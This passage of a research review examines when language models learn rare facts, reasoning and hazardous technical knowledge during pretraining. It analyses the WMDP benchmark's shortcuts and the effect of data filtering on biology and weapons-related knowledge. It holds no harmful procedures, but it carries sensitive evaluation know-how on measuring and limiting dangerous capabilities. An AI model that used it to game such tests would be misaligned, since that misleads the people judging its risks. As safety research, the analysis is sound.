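The two results are consistent if size helps most with facts whose frequency lies between a large model's threshold and a small model's. LMEnt's largest model has about six times as many parameters as its smallest, so its threshold should be about eight times lower, based on the exponent Gu and colleagues measured. If the smallest model needed a fact to appear in 1,000 passages, the largest would need about 130. Size would then help with facts that appear in several hundred passages, but neither model would learn facts that appear in only ten. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the models covered a thousandfold range of nominal sizes, and the frequencies of the rare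 tasks fell between the thresholds of the smallest and the largest.

LMEnt's models also had little chance to learn the rarest facts, whatever their size. A fact found in ten passages would appear only 60 times in six passes through Wikipedia, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000. The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has trained much larger models on LMEnt's data.

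Results from larger models support it. In Calderon and colleagues' and Li's tests, models far larger than LMEnt's kept gaining facts as size increased.

### Do the results apply to single facts?

The tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted require a model to learn a rule. Thousands of different examples all help it learn the same hidden order of 100 words, and it can then judge pairs it has never seen. A model learning a single fact usually has no such range of examples to learn from.

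Their measurements on the training pairs are closer to a test of facts, because a model can get these pairs right by memorising each answer separately, as it would a list of birthplaces. Larger models did better on rare training pairs too. Gu and colleagues' biographies, which consist of single facts, showed the same dependence on model size and frequency. When Gu and colleagues replaced the facts with exercises in calculating the slope of a line, they saw the same kind of jump, so rules and facts seem to behave similarly in this respect.

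The numbers are much less likely to carry over. Huang and colleagues' rarest task appeared once every ten batches, or about 5,000 times in a full run. A fact stated in 50 documents of the 2-trillion-token run described earlier would be about a thousand times rarer. Huang and colleagues warn that tasks with extreme frequencies may behave differently, and they didn't test very large models or models trained for much longer than usual. In Gu and colleagues' main experiments, facts appeared hundreds or thousands of times.

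With so few exposures, other limits could matter more than competition for space. A model might need a certain number of documents before it connects a name to the right answer, as Zucchet and colleagues suggest, or it might lose each gain before the next exposure. Larger models would probably still have an advantage, because Chang and colleagues measured larger gains and slower forgetting in them. But none of these experiments followed a natural fact that appears in only a few dozen documents through training at several model sizes, so the threshold for such facts is unknown.

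### Late in the run or only in a larger model

Gu and colleagues' exponent gives a rough idea of how much model size could matter. The table assumes that a model with 1 billion parameters can learn only facts that appear in at least 10,000 documents of its training set, and shows the corresponding thresholds for larger models trained on the same data.

| Parameters | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10,000 |
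| 10 billion | about 700 |
| 100 billion | about 50 |
| 1 trillion | about 4 |

The starting figure is invented, and the last two rows go far beyond the models that Gu and colleagues trained. Other estimates of the trade-off differ widely. In Smith and colleagues' formula, model size has a far greater effect relative to frequency.

In this example, a fact stated in 200 documents would be missing from the models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters at every checkpoint, apart from brief gains. A longer run on the same mix of text wouldn't help, because the fact's share of the data would stay the same. The model with 100 billion parameters could learn it. So when the rarest facts are described as learned late, this often means that only a larger model learns them.

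A fact's position relative to the threshold may also affect when a model learns it. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the training time needed rose steeply as the mixing ratio approached the threshold, so the last facts a model learns may be those just above its threshold. A larger model would have a lower threshold, so it should learn the same facts earlier. If a small model learns a fact near the end of training, testers can't assume that a large one will learn it equally late. Gu and colleagues also warn that a small model's results on a small, specialised source may reveal little or nothing about what a larger model will learn from it.

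Developers can also make a fact learnable by changing the data mix, as they do in an annealing phase. A fact that was too rare to learn during the main run could then become frequent enough that a model of the same size might learn it in the last few percent of training.

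## Does general reasoning arrive before rare knowledge?

If models learned to reason before they learned rare facts, testers could treat reasoning as an early warning that such knowledge may follow. The order depends on which reasoning test and which facts the testers choose, so any claim about it needs to specify both.

### A claim that evidence could refute

Suppose a tester picks a reasoning test and a pass mark. Let t_R be the first checkpoint at which the model passes, and let T be the end of pretraining. K(f, t) is the share of facts with document frequency f that the model gives correctly at checkpoint t. The claim is that there is some frequency f* such that

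$$K(f, t_R) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad K(f, T) \gg K(f, t_R) \qquad \text{for } f < f^{*}$$

General reasoning arrives before rare knowledge if the model still fails on nearly all facts rarer than f* when it first passes the reasoning test, and then learns a good share of them before pretraining ends. The claim is false if the model already knows most of those facts when it passes, or if it still lacks them when pretraining ends.

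General reasoning can arrive before rare knowledge simply because the model has not yet been trained on the documents that state the rare facts. If a model passes the reasoning test 5 percent of the way through a shuffled run, a fact stated in one document has a 95 percent chance of not having appeared yet, and a fact stated in ten documents has a 60 percent chance.

Reasoning might help a model learn rare facts, so that it learns more from each exposure after t_R than before. Chang and colleagues found that later checkpoints gained no more from a new passage than earlier ones, which is evidence against this, at least for easy passages and after the first 170 billion tokens.

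### The RoBERTa study and why it has dated

An early study of the order of learning found nearly the reverse of the claim. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model, and tested about 62 checkpoints from the million-step run. RoBERTa is a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

The grammar tests included labelling parts of speech and preferring a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The factual tests required the model to fill in a missing word, such as a named novelist's profession. The reasoning tests included working out which of three ages was the highest.

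On the labelling tests, 97 percent of the improvement came in the first fifth of training. On most of the tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of the run to reach 97 percent of its best score. It never learned many of the reasoning tasks. It did no better than guessing at comparing the sizes of objects, and on questions such as whether chickens always or never have horns, it scored best before any training. On a test of negation, its score rose, fell and rose again.

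The order was similar when the researchers trained the model on only Wikipedia, only news or only stories, but how quickly it learned facts depended on the training text. The model trained on stories learned facts very slowly, presumably because stories rarely state the Wikipedia facts in the test.

The study no longer describes current models, mainly because RoBERTa was small. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 56 times as many parameters and trained on about 45 times as much text. RoBERTa also had to give each answer by filling a single gap, so it could not write out intermediate steps. Its failure at reasoning is therefore weak evidence of when a large model learns to reason.

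The researchers also measured progress against the model's own best scores. Like the relative thresholds described earlier, this method can give a date for a skill the model never really learned.

### Where common facts fall among reasoning tasks

Using fixed thresholds, Liu, Sun and colleagues found that newer models acquired skills in a fairly stable order. The models learned to copy first. They then learned to make simple changes to text, find a fact in a given passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Simple logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last skills to develop.

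World knowledge here means common facts, such as a country's capital or currency. Models learned these facts after they could find the referent of a pronoun but before they could do multi-step arithmetic, so whether reasoning appears to come before knowledge depends on which task is used to test reasoning.

The number of steps in a task helped predict when a model learned it. Some tasks chained two simpler ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either part. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in three before both. All three exceptions involved picking out a word's first letter, which was apparently harder for the models than it looks.

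The study included no rare facts, so it can't show whether models learn them after the hardest reasoning tasks. It does show that "reasoning" is too broad a category for t_R to be a single point in training.

### Shortcuts that look like reasoning

A model can also pass a reasoning test without reasoning. When asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model should recall both areas and compare them, but it could instead pick the more familiar name or always pick the first one. France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo 2's pretraining text and Brazil 67.3 million times, so if the question mentions France first, both shortcuts lead to France, which is wrong.

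*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* describes which of these strategies models use at different points in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the model's choices from how often each name had appeared in training, the order of the names in the question, and the true values. They then repeated this, leaving out one of the three each time. If the predictions became much worse without the name counts, for example, the model was probably relying on familiarity.

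They first trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with sentences that stated the correct result of a comparison. The share of these sentences determined whether a model ever learned to compare.

| Share of comparison sentences | Strategies, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01% | Familiar name, then position for the rest of the run |
| 0.1% | Familiar name, then position, then correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
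| 1% | Familiar name, then correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps |

The researchers also selected text in which every country appeared about equally often. When they evened out the comparison sentences as well, the familiarity phase almost disappeared and the model made correct comparisons earliest. Selecting text this way changes its subject matter too, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of frequency.

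The same strategies appeared, largely in the same order, in OLMo 2 models trained without any added sentences. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models relied on position until the end of the main pretraining stage. Model size on natural text thus had an effect similar to that of the share of comparison sentences in the small experiments.

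These dates are evidence against a general rule that reasoning comes first. Hakimi and colleagues found that an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters could recall most of the well-known location facts they tested by about 105 billion training tokens. The OLMo 2 model of the same size never learned to compare two countries' areas. The two studies tested different facts and different versions of the model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can know many common facts long before it can use them in one simple step of reasoning.

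The shortcuts also make t_R easy to misjudge. Larger countries tend to appear more often in the text, so a model that picks the more familiar country will usually be wrong when asked which is smaller. Asking that question therefore exposes the familiarity shortcut. After 9 billion tokens, familiarity best explained the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value.

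Even after the small models had learned to compare, they still somewhat preferred familiar names. Late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. A model may therefore reason well about famous things before it reasons as well about obscure ones, and a test that uses only famous examples will make the skill seem to arrive earlier than it does.

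### Does knowledge need a larger model and reasoning more text?

Evidence from models of different sizes suggests that reasoning and knowledge do differ in some way. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked how developers should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. The usual estimate of training computation is

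$$C \approx 6PD$$

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With their smallest budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. At each budget, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on correct answers to knowledge questions, such as trivia, and did the same for programming tasks. They used programming as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. The best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less text than is usually recommended, while the best model for programming was smaller and trained on more text.

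The original training mix contained about 58 percent knowledge-rich documents and 20 percent code, which could have caused the difference. The researchers therefore varied the share of knowledge-rich text from 22 to 85 percent and the share of code from 11 to over 80 percent. A larger share of relevant text raised the best model size for both kinds of test, but at equal shares, the best size was still larger for knowledge than for code. The researchers suggest this is because facts are harder to compress than code. A model can use one programming rule in thousands of programs, but knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help it predict another's.

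This result concerns the best use of a budget and doesn't show when a model acquires each ability during a run. It does suggest that training a small model for longer improves its programming more than its knowledge. Such a model could pass a reasoning test and still lack rare facts at the end of training. This would fit the first half of the claim but not the second, because only a larger model would learn those facts, and the small one would not pick them up later in the run.

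The study also gives a reason to doubt that the difference is between knowledge and reasoning. Programming tests that covered more languages, and therefore rarer ones, seemed to favour larger models than tests in Python alone did, which suggests that uncommon programming languages behave a little more like factual knowledge. Roberts and colleagues did not design their tests to check this, so they offer it only as a hypothesis. They also varied the mix only at the smallest budget, and other kinds of reasoning may not behave like code.

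### Skills that models learn and then lose

The claim is about the first checkpoint at which a model passes a test, but the model may later lose the skill. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained models with 11.5 million parameters and tested whether they used a name to choose a pronoun. After "Sue cried because", a model should assign "she" a higher probability than "he", even though "he" is more common in the training text overall.

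In one model trained on web text, accuracy on such sentences reached 94 percent by step 925 and fell to nearly zero by step 3,500. The model had gone back to choosing the more common pronoun whenever the two cues conflicted. It still chose "he" correctly after "Tom cried because", so it had not lost the ability to handle these sentences in general. The training loss showed no sign of the change.

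The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which a girl's name and "she" often appear close together, but in none of the runs on web text. Changing the amount of text affected how far accuracy fell but not whether the rule survived. Li and Sreedhar conclude that the frequency of supporting examples determines which rules a model keeps.

The two collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited the stories directly. In one experiment, they changed only "an" to "a" before vowels. Accuracy on choosing "an" fell from 96 percent to 67 percent when they changed half of the cases, 13 percent when they changed nine in ten, and zero when they changed all of them. This is good evidence that the training text caused the loss. But each edit also added an example of the wrong usage, so the experiment shows the effect of text that contradicts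 a rule more clearly than the effect of text that rarely supports it.

Li and Sreedhar tried to restore a lost rule by inserting sentences that pair girls' names with "she" into the web text, at up to three times their density in the stories, but the rule did not reliably recover. Concentrating the sentences before the point of collapse also failed. One model kept the rule while the extra sentences continued and lost it when they stopped. The number of supporting examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. Before looking at the counts, Li and Sreedhar also made two predictions about how the balance of supporting and competing examples would rank the rules, and both were wrong.

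The loss seems to be mainly a problem for small models. In tests of public Pythia checkpoints, models of every size learned the pronoun rule early. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, lost it most completely, while those with 410 million or more kept it. A large model would probably keep a rule this common. Nobody has checked whether large models gain and lose rarer forms of reasoning in the same way, so a tester who sees an ability at one checkpoint should confirm it at later ones.

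### Reasoning that comes after pretraining

Developers now strengthen much of a model's reasoning in post-training, the stage after pretraining. They train the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), models usually learn language and facts about the world in pretraining, and learn to follow instructions and carry out complex reasoning in post-training.

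A comparison of thousands of open models partly supports this description. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining computation, then compared it with the scores of models that had only been pretrained. On MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, the pretrained models already scored close to the estimate. They scored far below it on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and on IFEval, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions.

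The highest scores within reach of small models show a similar contrast, ending close to the top in mathematics but well short of it on knowledge. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated highest score on the hard mathematics problems rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 0.15 to 0.52, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Post-training can't account for all of either rise, because developers also improved their pretraining over the same period.

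However, post-training added little on two other reasoning tests, BBH and MuSR, so the division is not simply between reasoning and knowledge. Part of the gain on mathematics may come from learning to set out a solution and give the answer in the expected form. In that case, post-training would reveal some ability the pretrained model already had.

Pretraining also affects how much a model can gain from later training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss at the end of pretraining predicted its later puzzle score well, and models pretrained for longer improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. A checkpoint's score can therefore understate how well it could reason after further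 training.

Developers also have some control over the order in which models acquire reasoning and rare knowledge. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) found that adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved performance on hard problems unlike those in training by 10.8 percent over reinforcement learning alone, with the same computation. *RLP* (2025) introduces reasoning training even earlier, by rewarding a model during pretraining for reasoning that helps it predict the next token. If these methods become common, results from today's models may not show when future models will learn to reason.

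Whether the claim is true of a given model depends on how hard the reasoning test is. If the test is a simple question of the form "if it rains, the ground gets wet", a large model may pass early in pretraining, while it still lacks many rare facts. If the test is competition mathematics, a typical model may pass only after post-training. In that case t_R is later than T, and the model has already learned most of the rare facts it will ever know by the time it passes.

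Post-training can also make a model seem to have learned facts that it already knew. Reasoning before answering can help a model retrieve facts it has already stored, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on obscure questions suggested. A tester who compared a pretrained model with its post-trained version might therefore see higher scores and wrongly conclude that the model had learned rare facts after it learned to reason.

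### Frequency and complexity as better guides

How often a fact or skill appears, and how many parts it has, seem to predict when models learn it better than whether it is called knowledge or reasoning. Models learn some facts, such as the capital of a large country, long before others, such as an obscure founding date. They also learn to find the referent of a pronoun long before they learn multi-step arithmetic, although both involve some reasoning. Frequency matters for skills too, as the comparison sentences showed. Huang and colleagues' models learned invented tasks roughly in order of how often the tasks appeared.

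Frequency also helps explain why models usually learn simple reasoning before rare facts. Almost any page can help a model learn to follow cause and effect, but only a few pages state the year a small museum opened.

The same account implies that models should learn rare, complicated reasoning later than common facts. An example might be using the season, the resin and the thickness of the layer to work out why a coat of lacquer failed to harden. Few documents go through such a diagnosis, and a model would need to combine several pieces of knowledge to do it. The results on entity comparison are consistent with this, since only the two larger OLMo 2 models learned to compare areas. However, comparing the areas of two countries is much simpler than a specialist's diagnosis.

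The labels are still somewhat informative. Roberts and colleagues found a difference between code and knowledge even when each made up the same share of the training text, probably because examples of a skill have more in common than separate facts do. Frequency is also hard to measure for a skill, because nobody can easily count every document that helps a model learn to reason about causes. Such counts can mislead badly even for a simple rule about pronouns, as Li and Sreedhar's failed predictions show.

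No study has yet tested both reasoning and recall of facts, grouped by how many training documents contain them, at the same checkpoints of a large model. Existing evidence indicates that large models probably acquire simple reasoning before most rare facts. It does not support treating general reasoning as a single milestone that must come before rare knowledge. A pretrained model that does badly on hard reasoning tests may already have a great deal of rare knowledge.

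## Is hazardous technical knowledge rare, and when do models have it?

Text about hazardous subjects is fairly common in pretraining data, but a particular hazardous fact may appear in only a few documents. A model could therefore learn a subject's vocabulary and basic principles long before it can recall the specialist details.

### A common topic can contain rare facts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched 410 million web documents for text related to biological threats, so that they could train language models without it. They first used a language model to scan 15,231 research papers for scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. About 35 million of the web documents, or 8.4 percent, contained at least two of the 6,178 terms on the final list.

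Most of these documents probably had little to do with biological threats. The list includes ordinary medical vocabulary such as "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", so a newspaper article about vaccines could easily contain two of the terms. When the language model judged about 75,000 of the matching web documents, it classed only 11 percent as relevant. (On the researchers' own test sets, 44 to 58 percent of the matching documents were relevant, but those sets contained far more relevant papers than the web does.)

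If the 11 percent figure holds throughout, relevant documents make up about 1 percent of the collection. A separate classifier, at a strict setting, picked out nearly the same share, 0.94 percent. The two estimates aren't independent, because the researchers trained the classifier partly on the language model's judgements.

Even 0.94 percent is about 3.9 million documents. If they are average in length, they contain about 4.7 billion tokens, more than all the Wikipedia text in the LMEnt experiments.

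The facts in those documents can still be rare. Suppose each document states one of 300,000 facts, and the facts follow the Zipfian pattern described earlier. The most common fact would appear in about 300,000 documents and the thousandth in about 300, but nine out of ten facts would appear in ten documents or fewer.

That example is invented, and finding the real frequencies would require a count for each fact, like the one Kandpal and colleagues made for quiz questions. The topic count is still useful because a model trained on millions of pages about a subject can often make a good guess about a detail that was not in its training data. Guessing helps more on a multiple-choice test than when the model has to supply the detail itself.

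### Textbook background, specialist findings and know-how

Hazardous technical knowledge ranges from textbook material to skills that people learn only by practice. Repairing a lacquer bowl can again serve as a harmless stand-in. The fact that this kind of lacquer hardens in humid air is textbook background, which any general account of the craft mentions. A specialist finding might be how much a certain additive shortens the hardening time, which could appear in one research paper, its abstract and a few reviews. Telling by touch when a coat is ready for the next one is hands-on know-how, which a teacher demonstrates and may never write down.

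The evidence on frequency suggests that a large model should learn the background early in pretraining. Whether it learns the specialist finding probably depends on its size and on which papers the developers include. Pretraining on text can't directly teach know-how that nobody has written down, but a model might infer some of it from related text, such as descriptions of repairs that went wrong.

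Models could therefore learn hazardous specialist findings late in pretraining but the textbook background earlier, and a single test score that combines the two would hide this difference.

### What WMDP measures

The most widely used public test of such knowledge is WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The project cost more than $200,000.

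Academics and technical consultants first described how a malicious person might use a language model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. The biology questions cover subjects such as virology, genetic engineering and the history of biological weapons. The cybersecurity questions range from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after a break-in, and the chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to using them. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

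A public test of the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about material close to it. Their questions covered earlier research that led to the dangerous knowledge (precursors), similar knowledge that was already public (neighbours), and individual parts of the dangerous knowledge (components). Li and colleagues removed every question that an expert considered sensitive, and had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.

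WMDP scores should therefore rise and fall with hazardous knowledge, although the questions don't test that knowledge directly. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones. Their public and private scores also stayed close to each other after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. This is good evidence that the biology questions are a useful proxy. However, the private questions came from the same project, so they could share any flaws in how the public ones were written, and the check didn't cover cybersecurity or chemistry.

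A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues reason that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that practical help may also require abilities WMDP doesn't test, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

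### How WMDP can date knowledge too early

Random guessing scores 25 percent on WMDP, but a model with no hazardous knowledge can score much higher. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. A checkpoint that did this would clear a 45 percent pass mark without knowing any biology.

The researchers also gave three models the answer options without the questions. The models still chose the right answer 50 to 55 percent of the time, and all three were right on the same 405 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, leaving a "robust" set of 868. The published figures imply that the models got 27 to 34 percent of this set right without seeing the questions, which is close to chance.

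Some of the 405 removed questions may have been valid, because a model with knowledge of biology can sometimes recognize that three of the four options are false, whatever the question was. The robust set tests knowledge better than the full set, but it may slightly understate how much a model has.

The size of the effect is clear from the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered text. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score s on a four-option test is

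$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the model's scores on three versions of the biology test. In the last version, the researchers never show the model the options together. They separately measure the probability it gives each answer, adjust for length, and treat the highest-scoring answer as its choice.

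| Version of the test | Questions | Score | Implied share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1,273 | 52.8% | 37% |
| Robust set | 868 | 43.2% | 24% |
| Options scored separately | 1,076 | 36.3% | 15% |

The same model therefore seems to know more than twice as much on the first version as on the last. Part of the gap arises because the model can't compare the options in the last version, which makes it harder. But shortcuts clearly contribute too, since a model trained without any documents that matched the keyword list still scored 40 percent on the full set.

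The cybersecurity questions have a different problem in that some test harmless knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) had people read a sample of 128 questions and judged that 20 did not concern dangerous knowledge. One was about the command that changes a file's permissions, which any beginner's guide to Linux explains.

They then estimated how well a model could do on the sample if it knew only the harmless answers. If it got 58 percent of the 20 harmless questions right, which was the overall score of the model they were studying, and guessed on the other 108, it would score

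$$\frac{0.58 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 108}{128} \approx 0.30$$

If it got all 20 right, it would score 37 percent. An early checkpoint could therefore rise well above chance just by learning basic computing. The researchers used their own judgement of what counts as dangerous, and a stricter or more lenient reader would get a different floor.

Cybersecurity scores can also rise because a model gets better at reasoning. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) examined how closely the questions match the documents that Li and colleagues supplied for unlearning experiments. They searched the documents on the same subject for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

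Even when a word matched, the document often had nothing to do with the question. Hu and colleagues inspected five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one document taught something that would help a model answer. In another case, the question asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out by following the code, but the matching document only contained the word "checksum".

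They estimate from these five cases that a model could learn the answers to about 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions from the collection, though five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Still, the keyword result alone shows that more than half of the answers have no obvious trace in the collection.

Models can still learn the answers in pretraining, since the web contains far more text on cybersecurity than the supplied collection does. But if a researcher tried to date this knowledge by counting exposures only in the supplied collection, a model would appear to have learned many answers before training on any relevant text. This error is less likely with the biology questions, because Li and colleagues wrote them from papers in the biology collection.

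Multiple-choice tests can also make a model seem to learn something later than it did. An early checkpoint may have learned a fact but not how to answer by choosing a letter. About a sixth of the text in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing phase came from a collection of instructions and exercises, many of them multiple-choice, so a rise in scores at that stage could partly reflect practice with the format. By the end of training, the format was no longer much of an obstacle. Training the finished model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice examples raised its score on the robust set by only two percentage points.

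### How early can models have this knowledge?

A model can gain some of the knowledge that WMDP tests in a fairly short training run. O'Brien and colleagues chose to train their unfiltered model long enough to reach 50 percent on the biology questions, which took 550 billion tokens, about 9 percent of the amount in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage.

The table compares this model with the two that Li and colleagues tested before unlearning. The general benchmark is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, including law, history and physics.

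| Model | WMDP biology, full set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, 6.9 billion parameters | 52.8% | 44.9% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 65.5% | 58.5% |
| Yi, 34 billion parameters | 76.3% | 72.9% |

In these three models, the biology score was higher than the general one, and the two rose together. Some of the difference must come from the shortcuts in the biology questions. On the robust set, the first model scored 43 percent, slightly below its MMLU score. Even so, the unfiltered model had learned some of this biology while it still got more than half of the general questions wrong, so the results don't suggest that models learn it only after mastering most other subjects.

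All three are finished models, so the scores can't show when during training each one learned the answers. Comparing WMDP scores with general benchmark scores across the checkpoints of one run would provide much better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for most of their models, so other researchers can make this comparison without training their own models.

O'Brien and colleagues put more scientific text into the annealing phase than the developers of OLMo 2 had. They wanted their unfiltered model to do well on the biology questions so that they could see clearly what filtering removed. Almost a quarter of the tokens in this phase came from academic papers. At the strict setting, their classifier flagged 2.02 percent of the annealing documents, compared with 0.94 percent of documents from earlier in training.

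In total, the model saw about 1.8 million relevant documents in the annealing phase and 3.9 million before it, so nearly a third appeared in the last 9 percent of the run. Annealing documents were on average about half as long as earlier ones, so the phase's share of relevant tokens was probably closer to 18 percent, still twice what an even spread would give.

A model trained in this way could learn many specialist findings late in training simply because the developers put the papers there. A test just before the annealing phase could miss much of what the finished model knows, although how much it missed would depend on the text the developers chose.

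### Why a procedure can arrive later than its facts

WMDP tests facts one at a time, so, as with the ten steps of the lacquer repair, a model can do well on it before it can give a complete procedure. If a model recalls each of n facts independently with probability p, the probability that it recalls them all is

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

For ten facts, this gives:

| Recall of each fact | Recall of all ten |
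|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose that the model's chance of recalling each fact rises steadily from zero at the start of training to 100 percent at the end. After the halfway point, the model is more likely than not to recall any given fact, but it is more likely than not to recall all ten only after 93 percent of the run. A tester who measured only recall of the complete procedure would see almost nothing for most of training and then a steep rise, even though the model learned the individual facts at a constant rate.

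If the same few manuals state all ten facts, a model's recall of one fact won't be independent of its recall of the others. A model that recalls each fact 90 percent of the time could recall all ten together as often as 90 percent of the time, if it always misses them together, or never, if it misses exactly one on every attempt. Its average score on individual questions would be the same in both cases.

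The facts also differ in difficulty. If a model recalls nine of them 99 percent of the time and the tenth only 10 percent of the time, its average is still about 90 percent, but it recalls all ten only 9 percent of the time, assuming its errors are independent. In the lacquer example, the tenth might be a specialist finding from one obscure paper. One rare fact can therefore determine when a model acquires the whole procedure, and a test made up mostly of common facts would barely reflect the delay.

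Reasoning can fill some gaps in recall. If a model recalls each fact 90 percent of the time and can work out half of those it fails to recall, it gets each one right 95 percent of the time and all ten 60 percent of the time. This only works for facts that follow from others the model knows. It might infer that a thicker coat of lacquer takes longer to harden, but it could hardly deduce the result of an experiment with a particular additive. The model also has to put the steps in the right order, and Li and colleagues say a model with a high WMDP score may lack that ability.

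A model that can look things up may not need to recall the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models trained without the flagged documents. The models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore use a published fact that it never learned in pretraining, as long as it could find it.

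O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds in such cases. The model could still explain a technical paper to someone who would not otherwise understand it. Searching helps little with know-how that nobody has written down, and a person who has read a correct description of a manual skill may still be unable to perform it.

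### What developers have said about finished models

Developers of leading models have judged the danger by how much help a complete system could give. O'Brien and colleagues quote three such judgements from 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months might reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution.

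These statements concern models that their developers have since replaced, and two of the three statements are explicitly precautionary. They show that developers could no longer confidently rule out serious help from the models, but they don't establish that the models could provide it.

They also can't show when the model acquired the underlying knowledge, because a finished system may combine facts from pretraining with reasoning learned in post-training and documents it finds on the web.

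## How far does filtering the pretraining data delay hazardous knowledge?

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a hazardous subject by removing text about it from the pretraining data. No filter finds all of that text, and text on related subjects contains some of the same information, so a model trained on filtered data usually still learns a little. Researchers therefore measure how far it lags behind one trained on the unfiltered data.

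### Filtering whole documents

The simplest filter estimates how likely each document is to concern the hazardous subject, and the developers delete every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of deleted documents that are hazardous. A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision, so the developers also delete more useful text.

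According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for hazardous biology had 98 percent recall but only 44 percent precision, and it removed over 8 percent of the training data. Its precision was probably even lower on ordinary web pages, because most of the pages that matched its keyword list were irrelevant.

Anthropic tested document filtering on knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents in each. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the margin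 above chance:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Filtering didn't significantly lower scores on general knowledge, harmless science, code or prose. But even the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. Assuming both models guessed when they didn't know an answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12 percent of the answers and the filtered model about 8 percent. The result shows that a filter can selectively reduce hazardous knowledge, but it's little evidence of how well filtering would work on a model that would otherwise learn a lot of it.

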